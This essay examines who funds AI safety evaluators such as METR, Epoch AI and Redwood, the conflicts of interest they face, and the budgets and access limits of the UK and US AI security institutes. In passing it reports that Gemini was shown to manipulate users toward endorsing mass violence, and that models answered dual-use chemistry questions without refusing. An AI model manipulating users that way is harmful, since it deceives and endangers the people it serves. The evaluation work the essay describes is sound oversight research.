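A project grant pays for a particular piece of work, so the donor has a large say in the subject. Founders Pledge, a charity that guides entrepreneurs' giving, gave $500,000 to FAR.AI for work on whether models manipulate people, and $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force on the same problem. FAR.AI had already shown that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although the model refused when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Private donors are also paying for part of a regulator's preparation, because FAR.AI is building its new tests for a consortium that serves the EU AI Office. The office has to enforce safety standards in this area but, in Founders Pledge's view, lacks the capacity.

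General support lets the evaluator decide what to test and move money from salaries to computing if a developer releases a model at short notice. Some donors give to pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, whose staff choose the recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends recipients to its wealthy backers. Individuals also give directly, often from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder proposes where the money should go.

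A donor's leverage comes from later instalments and from the decision to renew.

### METR's donors

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and announced its independence in December 2023. Its first large funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED that brings donors together to fund big projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research institute RAND to build and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

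METR's tax filing for 2024, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million. Contributions made up 99.7% of the revenue, and investment income made up the rest. Pay accounted for about half of the spending. The highest salary METR itself reported was about $244,000, which is high for a charity but low for people whom AI companies want to hire. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that recruitment is the main limit on its work, and that fundraising partly limits recruitment because METR competes with developers for staff.

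The organisation has grown quickly since then. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) asked donors for around $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in total. By August 2026, METR had raised $71 million in commitments. It has about 35 employees, so wages at $300,000 each would come to $10.5 million a year. If wages are still half of its costs, $71 million would last METR a little over three years at its present size, or less if it expands as planned.

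METR names many of its supporters. They include:

- foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Sijbrandij Foundation
- the Longview and Effektiv Spenden pooled funds, and donors acting on SFF's recommendations
- individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and others such as Dylan Field, who runs the software company Figma
- AISI

A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. The contract probably began after 2024, since METR's filing for that year shows no income from services.

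METR has enough donors that it could probably survive losing any one of them. But its donor list is incomplete, ending with "many others", and gives no amounts, so an outsider can't tell whether two or three donors provide most of the money.

### METR's rules on conflicts of interest

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any remaining ones in the affected assessment. The summary on its website doesn't list the ties that would disqualify someone from working on an assessment.

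The clearest rule is the ban on gifts from developers' employees. METR's *Why donate?* extends it to gifts made "at the direction of" such employees, who could otherwise give through a donor-advised fund or a relative. In an earlier appeal, however, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

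Barnes used to work at OpenAI and sold all her shares in the company to limit any conflict with METR's work. She had also signed OpenAI's exit agreement, which included a clause against disparaging the company, though she understands that the agreement is unlikely to be enforceable.

METR disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

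Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as assessors are in established industries. METR's approach, by contrast, depends on donors being willing to cover the cost of this work indefinitely.

### Epoch AI and Redwood Research

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tracks trends in AI, publishes far more detail about its income. Its *Funders* page gives the date and size of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. These donations add up to about $50.1 million since June 2022, of which about $47.8 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in a single donation in October 2026. Most of its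 support is general, but it also gave $600,000 for computing, a cost that developers' credits might otherwise cover.

Epoch also does paid work for developers. It built the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch says it charges at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and it puts any profit into public research. It seeks full editorial control over publishable results. The page doesn't list how much each client paid, so the 96% is Coefficient's share of listed donations, which is higher than its share of Epoch's total income.

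Epoch also invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that they would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a financial interest in that progress.

Redwood Research, whose chief scientist took part in the Hugging Face investigation, shows how uneven donated income can be. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it kept spending $2.9 million a year. The drop, which the essay treats as a sign of fragility, may partly reflect accounting, since American nonprofits usually record a multi-year pledge as income in the year the donor makes it. Redwood had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for about two more years at that rate of spending.

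Coefficient has since given Redwood $36 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Stan presents this grant as the funding for the Hugging Face investigation, but MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, did the work as a contractor for METR, so METR's donors may have paid for some or all of his time.

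### Donors with ties to developers

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the usual example of a donor with a stake in a developer. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and also gives to organisations that assess AI companies. Epoch lists a $600,000 gift from him in January 2025.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also names Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, but gives no amount. It adds that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. These claims deserve some caution because the essay is inconsistent elsewhere, giving $336 million first as Coefficient's spending on AI safety since 2017 and later as its spending on all causes since 2011.

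Tallinn also backs SFF, and METR lists donations that SFF recommended, so some of METR's money probably comes from him, an early investor in Anthropic. METR's rule against donations from employees of AI companies doesn't mention investors, so it apparently allows them to give millions. An investor with a large stake in Anthropic may have much more to lose from a damaging report than a recently hired engineer does.

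Other donors on METR's list have weaker ties to AI developers. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, ran Google for ten years. Jane Street invested in Anthropic in 2025, but METR's donors there are individuals, not the firm.

Coefficient has closer ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and used to run Coefficient, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) adds that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic and that several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient.

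It is less clear whether Coefficient funds METR. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient gave about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor in 2022 and that METR has deliberately diversified its funding since then. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its donors. Gyges argues that Coefficient still funds METR indirectly, because METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient paid for.

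Coefficient gave RAND $10 million. A copy of the grant entry in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* describes a three-year gift, made in September 2025, for RAND's work on Canary. METR is RAND's partner on that project, so some of the money may well have reached METR or freed other RAND money for it, but the entry names only RAND as the recipient. RAND's *Canary* names The Audacious Project as the main funder, with additional support from RAND's discretionary funds and from partners. Gyges concedes that there is no proof of a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR. Even if all $10 million did, it would equal about 14% of the $71 million METR raised in 2026.

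### Whether the ties compromise evaluators

Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks many METR staff would have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under the same standard. On this view, it doesn't matter whether anyone has asked for a more favourable report. Auditing rules exclude people with close ties because outsiders can't see how those ties affected a judgement.

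That is a fair standard for a body with a regulator's powers, and Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. It is harder to apply in a field this small. People who know enough to assess a frontier developer have often worked at one or have friends who do, and the donors who took the risks seriously early on often also invested early in a company that advertised its concern for safety. Strict exclusion might leave very few qualified evaluators. The standard would be easier to apply to individual assessments, for example by keeping someone whose partner works at Anthropic off reviews of Anthropic.

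Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that donors don't direct results. Donations to METR through its usual online platform are unrestricted and arrive in batches, and Epoch's funding is mostly general support. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is critical of the whole system, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants. An evaluator may still worry about whether its funding will be renewed. Epoch would have to shrink drastically if Coefficient stopped funding it, while METR is better protected because it has more donors.

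Evaluators with these ties have also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

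These examples are good evidence against the crudest charge, that donors buy silence, but weaker evidence against subtle leniency. SaferAI still ranks Anthropic first, which could be accurate or could reflect connections between the two. Since the donors' ties are mainly to Anthropic, a better test would be whether the same evaluators treat Anthropic more gently than OpenAI or Google when the evidence is similar. The METR review is also harder to interpret because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from it. Anthropic had that right because it controlled access, so METR would have faced the same restriction whoever its donors were.

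Donors probably have more influence over which evaluators exist than over what those evaluators write. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, said in May 2026 that the field had "effectively one big funder", which had turned down his request for $1 million. A funder that dominant can shape the field without commenting on a draft, because groups whose questions don't interest it may never get started.

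Donor funding could also bias evaluators towards alarm. Tallinn and Coefficient give money to this field largely because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might have trouble persuading them that its next project was urgent. It's hard to say whether this influence is stronger than that of their investments, which could push evaluators towards reassurance. I'd guess that the donors' beliefs have more influence than their investments on most people who choose to work at a nonprofit evaluator.

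### Gifts from developers' staff after a listing

Donations may grow much larger. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan reports that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since done so, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Its seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated at up to $37.8 billion.

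Berger's figure of $40 billion a year covers every cause, and most of the money will go to things other than AI. But even a thousandth of it would be $40 million a year, nearly five times what METR spent in 2024.

METR's rule excludes direct gifts from Anthropic employees, which may cost it a lot of money. The rule is less clear about indirect gifts and former employees. If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund and the fund's staff independently choose METR, the employee hasn't directed the gift. Someone who leaves Anthropic and keeps the shares is no longer an employee. As more of the field's money comes from such people, METR will have to decide whether its rule is about who makes the gift or where the wealth came from. A rule about the source of the wealth would be much harder to enforce and would probably exclude some of METR's current donors.

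Another problem, Stan points out, is that funding for independent scrutiny would rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that about $32 million a year in AI safety grants disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. A crash in AI shares could wipe out even more funding, perhaps just when developers were cutting their own safety budgets. An evaluator could protect itself by building reserves in good years and keeping them out of AI shares, the opposite of Epoch's hedge.

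## The budget of the UK AI Security Institute

AISI is publicly funded, so it needs no fees from the developers it tests, and a crash in AI shares wouldn't cut off its income the way it might cut off a nonprofit's. Its 2025/26 budget of £66 million was around ten times what METR spent in 2024. But AISI has no legal right to see a model before release, so it relies on developers for access, much as METR does.

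### From £100 million to £60 million a year

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government committed an initial £100 million to what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Later that year the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The £100 million had no fixed end date, so it isn't comparable with the annual budgets that followed.

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Spending Review of June 2025, which set departmental budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million. Civil Service World reported in *Spending Review* that the money came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for building and adopting AI.

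In its research budgets, DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. AISI's budget therefore falls by 9% in cash terms in 2026/27 and then stays flat. Inflation makes the real-terms cut larger, as the table shows for two assumed rates.

| Financial year | Planned budget | In 2025/26 prices, 2% inflation | In 2025/26 prices, 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
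| 2025/26 | £66m | £66.0m | £66.0m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | £58.3m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | £56.6m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | £54.9m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | £53.3m |

By the last year, AISI would have 16% less than in 2025/26 at 2% inflation, or 19% less at 3%.

In a footnote to its figures, DSIT says the money is to "maintain current operations". It's hard to see how a shrinking budget would do that, unless 2025/26 included some one-off costs or AISI expected to become more efficient. DSIT gave no explanation. Its overall research budget was due to grow in real terms. Of the nine organisations and programmes it listed, only AISI and the UK's contribution to EU programmes were allocated less for 2026/27 than for the year before, and the EU figure fell largely for technical reasons.

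HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI on October 24, and the Chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget four days later. In the announcement, the Treasury didn't specify which years the money covers. At 2% inflation, AISI would have needed about £37 million on top of the £240 million to keep its 2025/26 budget level in real terms over the four years. If the whole £120 million arrives by March 2030, it will be about three times the amount needed to avoid that real-terms cut. Spread evenly over the last three years of the plan, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

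The Treasury also wants AISI to go beyond its current operations by testing new systems and developing technical standards, so some of the new money may go on new duties.

### Who can change the budget

MPs approve totals for the whole department rather than voting on AISI's budget separately. DSIT (2026) put the department's capital budget, which includes research, at £14.5 billion for 2025/26. AISI's £66 million is less than 0.5% of that. In the more detailed breakdown, AI shares a heading with broadband and the media regulator Ofcom.

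Ministers and officials have more control. DSIT described its yearly figures as a guide and kept the freedom to move money between years, reallocate what a programme doesn't spend, and cut back investments that don't deliver. AISI is a directorate of the department and has no statute of its own, so ministers could shrink or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. A nonprofit with reserves is in some ways better protected if its funders change their minds.

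In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). By September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office, though AISI's website still listed it under DSIT at the end of November. The reorganisation doesn't appear to have weakened political support for AISI, given the £120 million, but the minister who speaks for AI policy may no longer control AISI's budget.

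### What the money buys

DSIT's budget plan has a single line for AISI and does not separate wages, computing, testing and grants, so it cannot be used to estimate the share spent on testing models.

Wages are probably a large part of the total. Suppose each employee costs £150,000 a year, including pension and overheads. Employing 400 people would then use all £60 million, while employing 200 would leave £30 million. If pay rose by 3% a year under the original plan, the same 200 people would cost almost £34 million after four years, and the extra would have to come out of computing, tests or grants. AISI could hold pay down instead, but it recruits from the same small pool of specialists as the developers. A House of Commons committee that examined AI safety in November 2026 named access to talent as one of the two things that had made AISI's work possible.

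Testing is also getting more expensive because agents use far more tokens on longer tasks. As models become able to do these tasks, a fixed budget will cover fewer full tests unless token prices fall as fast as token use rises.

AISI can use the UK AI Research Resource, the government's separately funded network of supercomputers for AI research. AISI's budget therefore understates public spending on its work.

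AISI also supports outside work, including METR's. The Challenge Fund has £5 million and offers up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The £5 million is about 8% of AISI's 2025/26 budget and would fund 25 projects at the maximum grant. DSIT opened the fund to researchers and nonprofits worldwide in March 2025, promised decisions within 12 weeks and gave priority to work that wouldn't happen otherwise. A £200,000 grant can cover a researcher's salary for a year or more, whereas the developers' open programmes typically give $1,000 in credits.

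The Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI launched in July 2025, supports research on keeping advanced AI under human control. It combines AISI's money with contributions from other governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. Anthropic's contribution creates a weaker tie than a fee for testing would, because the money goes to outside researchers, but AISI still has some reason to want the partnership to continue.

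### Access by agreement

Like any other outside evaluator, AISI needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to new models, that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

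Developers also decide when AISI gets access to a model. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, so if a developer provides a model ten days before release, AISI can't finish them before the release, even with a larger budget. The extra £120 million could pay for more staff and more tests in parallel, but it doesn't oblige developers to provide models earlier.

Developers have reasons to cooperate with AISI. A skilled team tests their models for free and can draw on government knowledge of national security threats that a private evaluator would struggle to obtain. AISI also presents itself as a constructive partner that helps companies find weaknesses in their safeguards. In effect, taxpayers subsidise part of the developers' safety work. This may be worth the money if it makes the models safer, but it means the companies that profit from a model pay a smaller share of the cost of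 checking it.

One argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary is that a company that trusts AISI may offer more than a law would require, such as a version of its model without safeguards or its engineers' time. A company compelled by law might provide only the minimum. But a voluntary arrangement works only while developers want to cooperate. They are most likely to lose interest when a test threatens to delay an important release, which is also when the public most needs the result.

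A legal power would also have limits. The committee notes that companies in the United States and China develop most leading models, outside the reach of British law. Parliament could probably make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer might then release the model elsewhere first.

### Who pays for the model use

AISI doesn't appear to have disclosed whether it pays to use the models it tests. Its cyber studies give the cost of runs in dollars, which suggests that it pays for at least some use of released models, but a team with free credits could calculate the same figures from list prices. Free use is more likely for unreleased models, because they have no list price.

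A test of 1,000 runs of 100 million tokens each costs between $85,000 and $1 million, depending on the price per token. At $1.33 to the pound, twenty such tests a year would cost between about £1.3 million and £15 million, or 2% to 25% of a £60 million budget. If developers provide the tokens free, AISI could be receiving in-kind support worth more than METR's total spending in 2024. It would help if AISI published the amount, as METR did for the Hugging Face investigation.

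Elsewhere, the government openly accepts large gifts of credits. The Treasury's October package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in model credits, which could be worth twice the public money and more than three times AISI's planned annual budget. The lab is separate from AISI and isn't meant to test models, and the credits may cost the developers well below £200 million. Still, a government that wants to keep those credits may be slower to confront either company over a bad test result.

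Public funding means AISI has no paying client to please, but ministers have their own reasons to prefer good news about AI. The package that funds AISI also aims to attract investment and speed up AI adoption. According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the Treasury cited estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

### What AISI publishes and what it shares privately

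AISI publishes research on AI capabilities, a report on trends at the frontier and some results for individual models. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to write and run evaluations. Other evaluators can use Inspect instead of building their own tools, so AISI's spending on it reduces their costs too.

AISI gives developers details that it doesn't publish. Details of an attack that defeats a model's safeguards help the developer fix them, but could also help criminals if published before the fix is ready. AISI's analysis of how someone might cause harm with a model also draws on sensitive information about methods and threat actors. This secrecy is reasonable, but it makes AISI's value hard to judge from outside. If AISI privately persuades a developer to strengthen its safeguards, the most useful result of the test may never be published.

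A published AISI result is not official approval of a model. AISI wrote in its early account of its methods that the science was too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

AISI has been willing to deliver bad news. On November 29, 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A government trying to promote AI might have preferred not to publicise this warning. But the letter is only modest evidence of independence, because it supported an argument that Burnham had already decided to make. A finding that embarrassed ministers or threatened a major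 investment would be a better test.

### Scrutiny in Parliament

On October 13, 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about matters including how they work with AISI, and then took evidence from AISI. The session, described in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), began with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns.

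In its November report, the committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" and says the UK must keep funding expertise at the frontier. The summary doesn't compare AISI's results with their cost, and none of the ten gaps it identifies in Britain's AI safety framework is about AISI's budget. Most are about powers, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims and of any power to halt a release. The committee apparently considers AISI's weak legal position more urgent than its funding, which fits the evidence on timing and access.

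The government hasn't committed to such powers. Narayan (2026) told the committee in September that it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In November Burnham went further and set out four principles, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked whether developers would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from his conversations with the companies, including Anthropic. He presented them as the start of a discussion ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so for now AISI still has to ask developers to cooperate.

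## US federal money for model testing

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also tests models at public expense and needs developers' agreement to see them before release. Its budget is about an eighth of AISI's and much less certain, because Congress funds it one year at a time and is often months late, while AISI has planned figures up to 2030.

The Biden administration set up CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a new director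 lost the job within days in April 2026 and that the next one resigned after a few months. NIST's head has been acting director since then.

### From the President's request to the spending plan

The federal fiscal year begins on October 1, but work on its budget starts more than a year earlier. NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it and passes it to the White House budget office. The President then sends Congress a single budget for the whole government. The process takes so long that work on one year's budget overlaps with work on the next. In June 2026, when Congress was still working on the 2027 budget, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) already listed the steps for the 2028 request.

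Congress can ignore the budget request. The House and Senate each draft a bill, then agree on a common text and send it to the President to sign. The fiscal 2026 law set a total for NIST's research account, and an explanatory statement specified how much of it was for AI. A clause of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives that statement the same standing as one from a formal House and Senate conference.

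Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes a requirement that NIST spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is to expand the work through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give CAISI less and still comply.

The House passed the 2026 bill by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The fiscal year it covered had begun nearly four months earlier. Agencies then had 45 days to send the appropriations committees a spending plan, which the executive branch also reviews. The plans were due more than five months into the fiscal year.

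NIST doesn't have to spend all the money in the year it receives it. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows it received $51.0 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38.2 million. For 2026, it planned to commit $70.0 million, although Congress had provided $56.0 million. Most of the difference is probably money left over from 2025. These totals cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show how much CAISI spent.

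### $10 million, $11 million and $28 million

The table gives the main figures from NIST's budget office. The CAISI figures are NIST's own, and the starting figure is slightly higher than the limit Congress set.

| Millions of dollars | 2026, enacted | 2027, President's request | 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST in total | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| NIST's laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
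| NIST's AI work | 56.0 | 73.0 | No figure |
| CAISI | 11.0 | 28.0 | No figure |

The President asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by more than half, mainly by dropping local projects that members of Congress had added and ending a programme for small manufacturers. AI was the only area where he proposed an increase beyond inflation, and the whole increase was for CAISI.

NIST's documents differ slightly on the size of that increase. The budget submission gives a total of $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million increase, whereas Gates and Szakal give $28.0 million. Gates and Szakal apparently credit CAISI with the full $17.0 million proposed increase in NIST's AI budget, which consists of $16.053 million for CAISI's expansion and $0.947 million for inflation across all the AI work.

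NIST doesn't explain why it starts from $11 million when Congress allowed up to $10 million. Its AI budget is exactly $1 million above the $55 million minimum, so the extra million may have gone to CAISI, though that would seem to break the limit. NIST may instead be adding about $1 million that it was already spending, which fits the wording better because Congress provided the $10 million "to expand" existing work.

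AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. CAISI has 13% to 14% as much, and would have 35% as much if the full increase raised its budget to $28 million. If Britain's additional money raises AISI's budget to £100 million a year, CAISI's $28 million would be about a fifth of that. The rest of NIST's AI budget narrows the gap a little because it pays for measurement research that CAISI can use.

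The proposed increase would pay for 34 new posts, most of them technical, with salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. METR, a charity, paid a top salary of about $244,000 in 2024, so NIST would struggle to outbid it, let alone a developer. Pay and benefits would take less than a third of the new money in the first year, partly because NIST assumes the posts will be vacant for a quarter of that year. The rest includes about $3 million for research contracts and $1.8 million for equipment. The budget has no separate line for model use.

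With benefits, the new posts would cost an average of about $200,000 each. At that rate, CAISI's current annual budget of $10 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing or contracts. Small tests are still affordable. CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts on a simulated corporate network, which used at most a billion tokens in total. At $10 per million tokens, that is at most $10,000. A thousand attempts of that length could cost $1 million, a tenth of the budget.

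### The unfinished 2027 bill

In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organisations wrote to House appropriators asking them to raise funding for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). The signatories included FAR.AI and the software company Workday.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 spending bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill, the House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), would give NIST's research account $1 billion, but $274.6 million of that is for local projects. The remaining $725.4 million for the laboratories is about $118 million less than they received in 2026. The bill's NIST section sets no amount for CAISI, so any increase for CAISI would have to come out of this smaller total.

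The House Science Committee, which writes the laws that define CAISI's duties, can authorise spending but can't provide the money. In June, it approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to 0. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed amendments to raise CAISI's authorised funding to $100 million and let it hire enough experts to do its job, but he withdrew both. The committee accepted another amendment requiring CAISI to assess AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. If the bill becomes law, CAISI will have to cover this difficult subject as well, with no guarantee of more money.

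Congress didn't finish the 2027 spending bills before the fiscal year began. The House approved a stopgap on September 1 to fund the government until December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). At the end of November, another stopgap was the most likely outcome, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). It would keep agencies at existing funding levels, and the administration has reportedly suggested extending it to March 31.

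CAISI would then operate on roughly its old budget for at least the first half of fiscal 2027, unless Congress made an exception or NIST found money elsewhere. The 34 posts could stay empty for twice as long as NIST assumed. If Congress misses the December deadline, agencies will face their third funding lapse of 2026, which would probably interrupt most of CAISI's work.

### Help from developers, other agencies and Scale AI

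CAISI stretches its budget by relying on other organizations' models and staff. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

Other agencies also lend expertise. In November 2024, NIST announced a taskforce that brought in specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, to test models for national security risks. This is a sensible way to get nuclear or biological expertise that CAISI couldn't afford to employ full time. But the specialists' own agencies pay their wages and can call them back, so CAISI has limited control over how much help it gets.

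The best-documented example of shared work is a chemistry test called DualChem, which Scale AI released on October 28, 2026. Scale's partnership with the government, which the two announced in February 2025, is a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for a federal laboratory and a company to do research together. Federal law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such a project but not money to the company, so CAISI couldn't pay Scale for its share of the work under the agreement.

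According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its experience building tests. Experts selected 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making chemicals, and evaluators with PhDs reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one.

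Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised that they might be dual-use.

These results suggest a weakness in the safeguards, but they don't show how much more a novice could do with a model's help. Researchers would need an uplift study to measure that, though DualChem is cheaper to run and easier to repeat on each new model. Scale has kept DualChem's questions private.

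The arrangement gave CAISI a test it might not have been able to afford, though it took 20 months. Scale also benefits, because the project advertises its services to a large potential customer. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other subjects. But if CAISI uses DualChem on Meta's models, it will rely on a test from a company that Meta partly owns. This problem is smaller because the government chose the subject and controls its own conclusions, but CAISI needs enough chemists of its own to check Scale's work.

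### Classified cyber testing under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that put national security agencies in charge of judging how dangerous models are in cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, which handles electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies must consult NIST, but the order doesn't give it a share in that decision.

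A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days would be long enough for many thorough tests, but the access period could be shorter. Participation is voluntary, and this part of the order expressly does not authorise a licensing system.

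Developers may feel pressure to cooperate even though doing so is officially voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that wants to avoid a similar suspension has good reason to consult the government early.

The order provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the cyber testing and their other duties under it from their existing budgets. The only cost the order explicitly assigns is for its own publication, which the Department of War must pay. The Congressional Research Service says the order leaves the resources for the testing unclear, and that the Treasury didn't specifically request 2027 funding for another of its new duties, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The NSA's budget is classified, so the public can't see how much the agency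 spends on the testing.

There is a good practical case for using the NSA. It already employs skilled hackers with security clearances, while CAISI's request for 2027 includes only two senior specialists in cyber offence. Keeping a test secret also makes it harder for developers to train on it and for attackers to learn from it.

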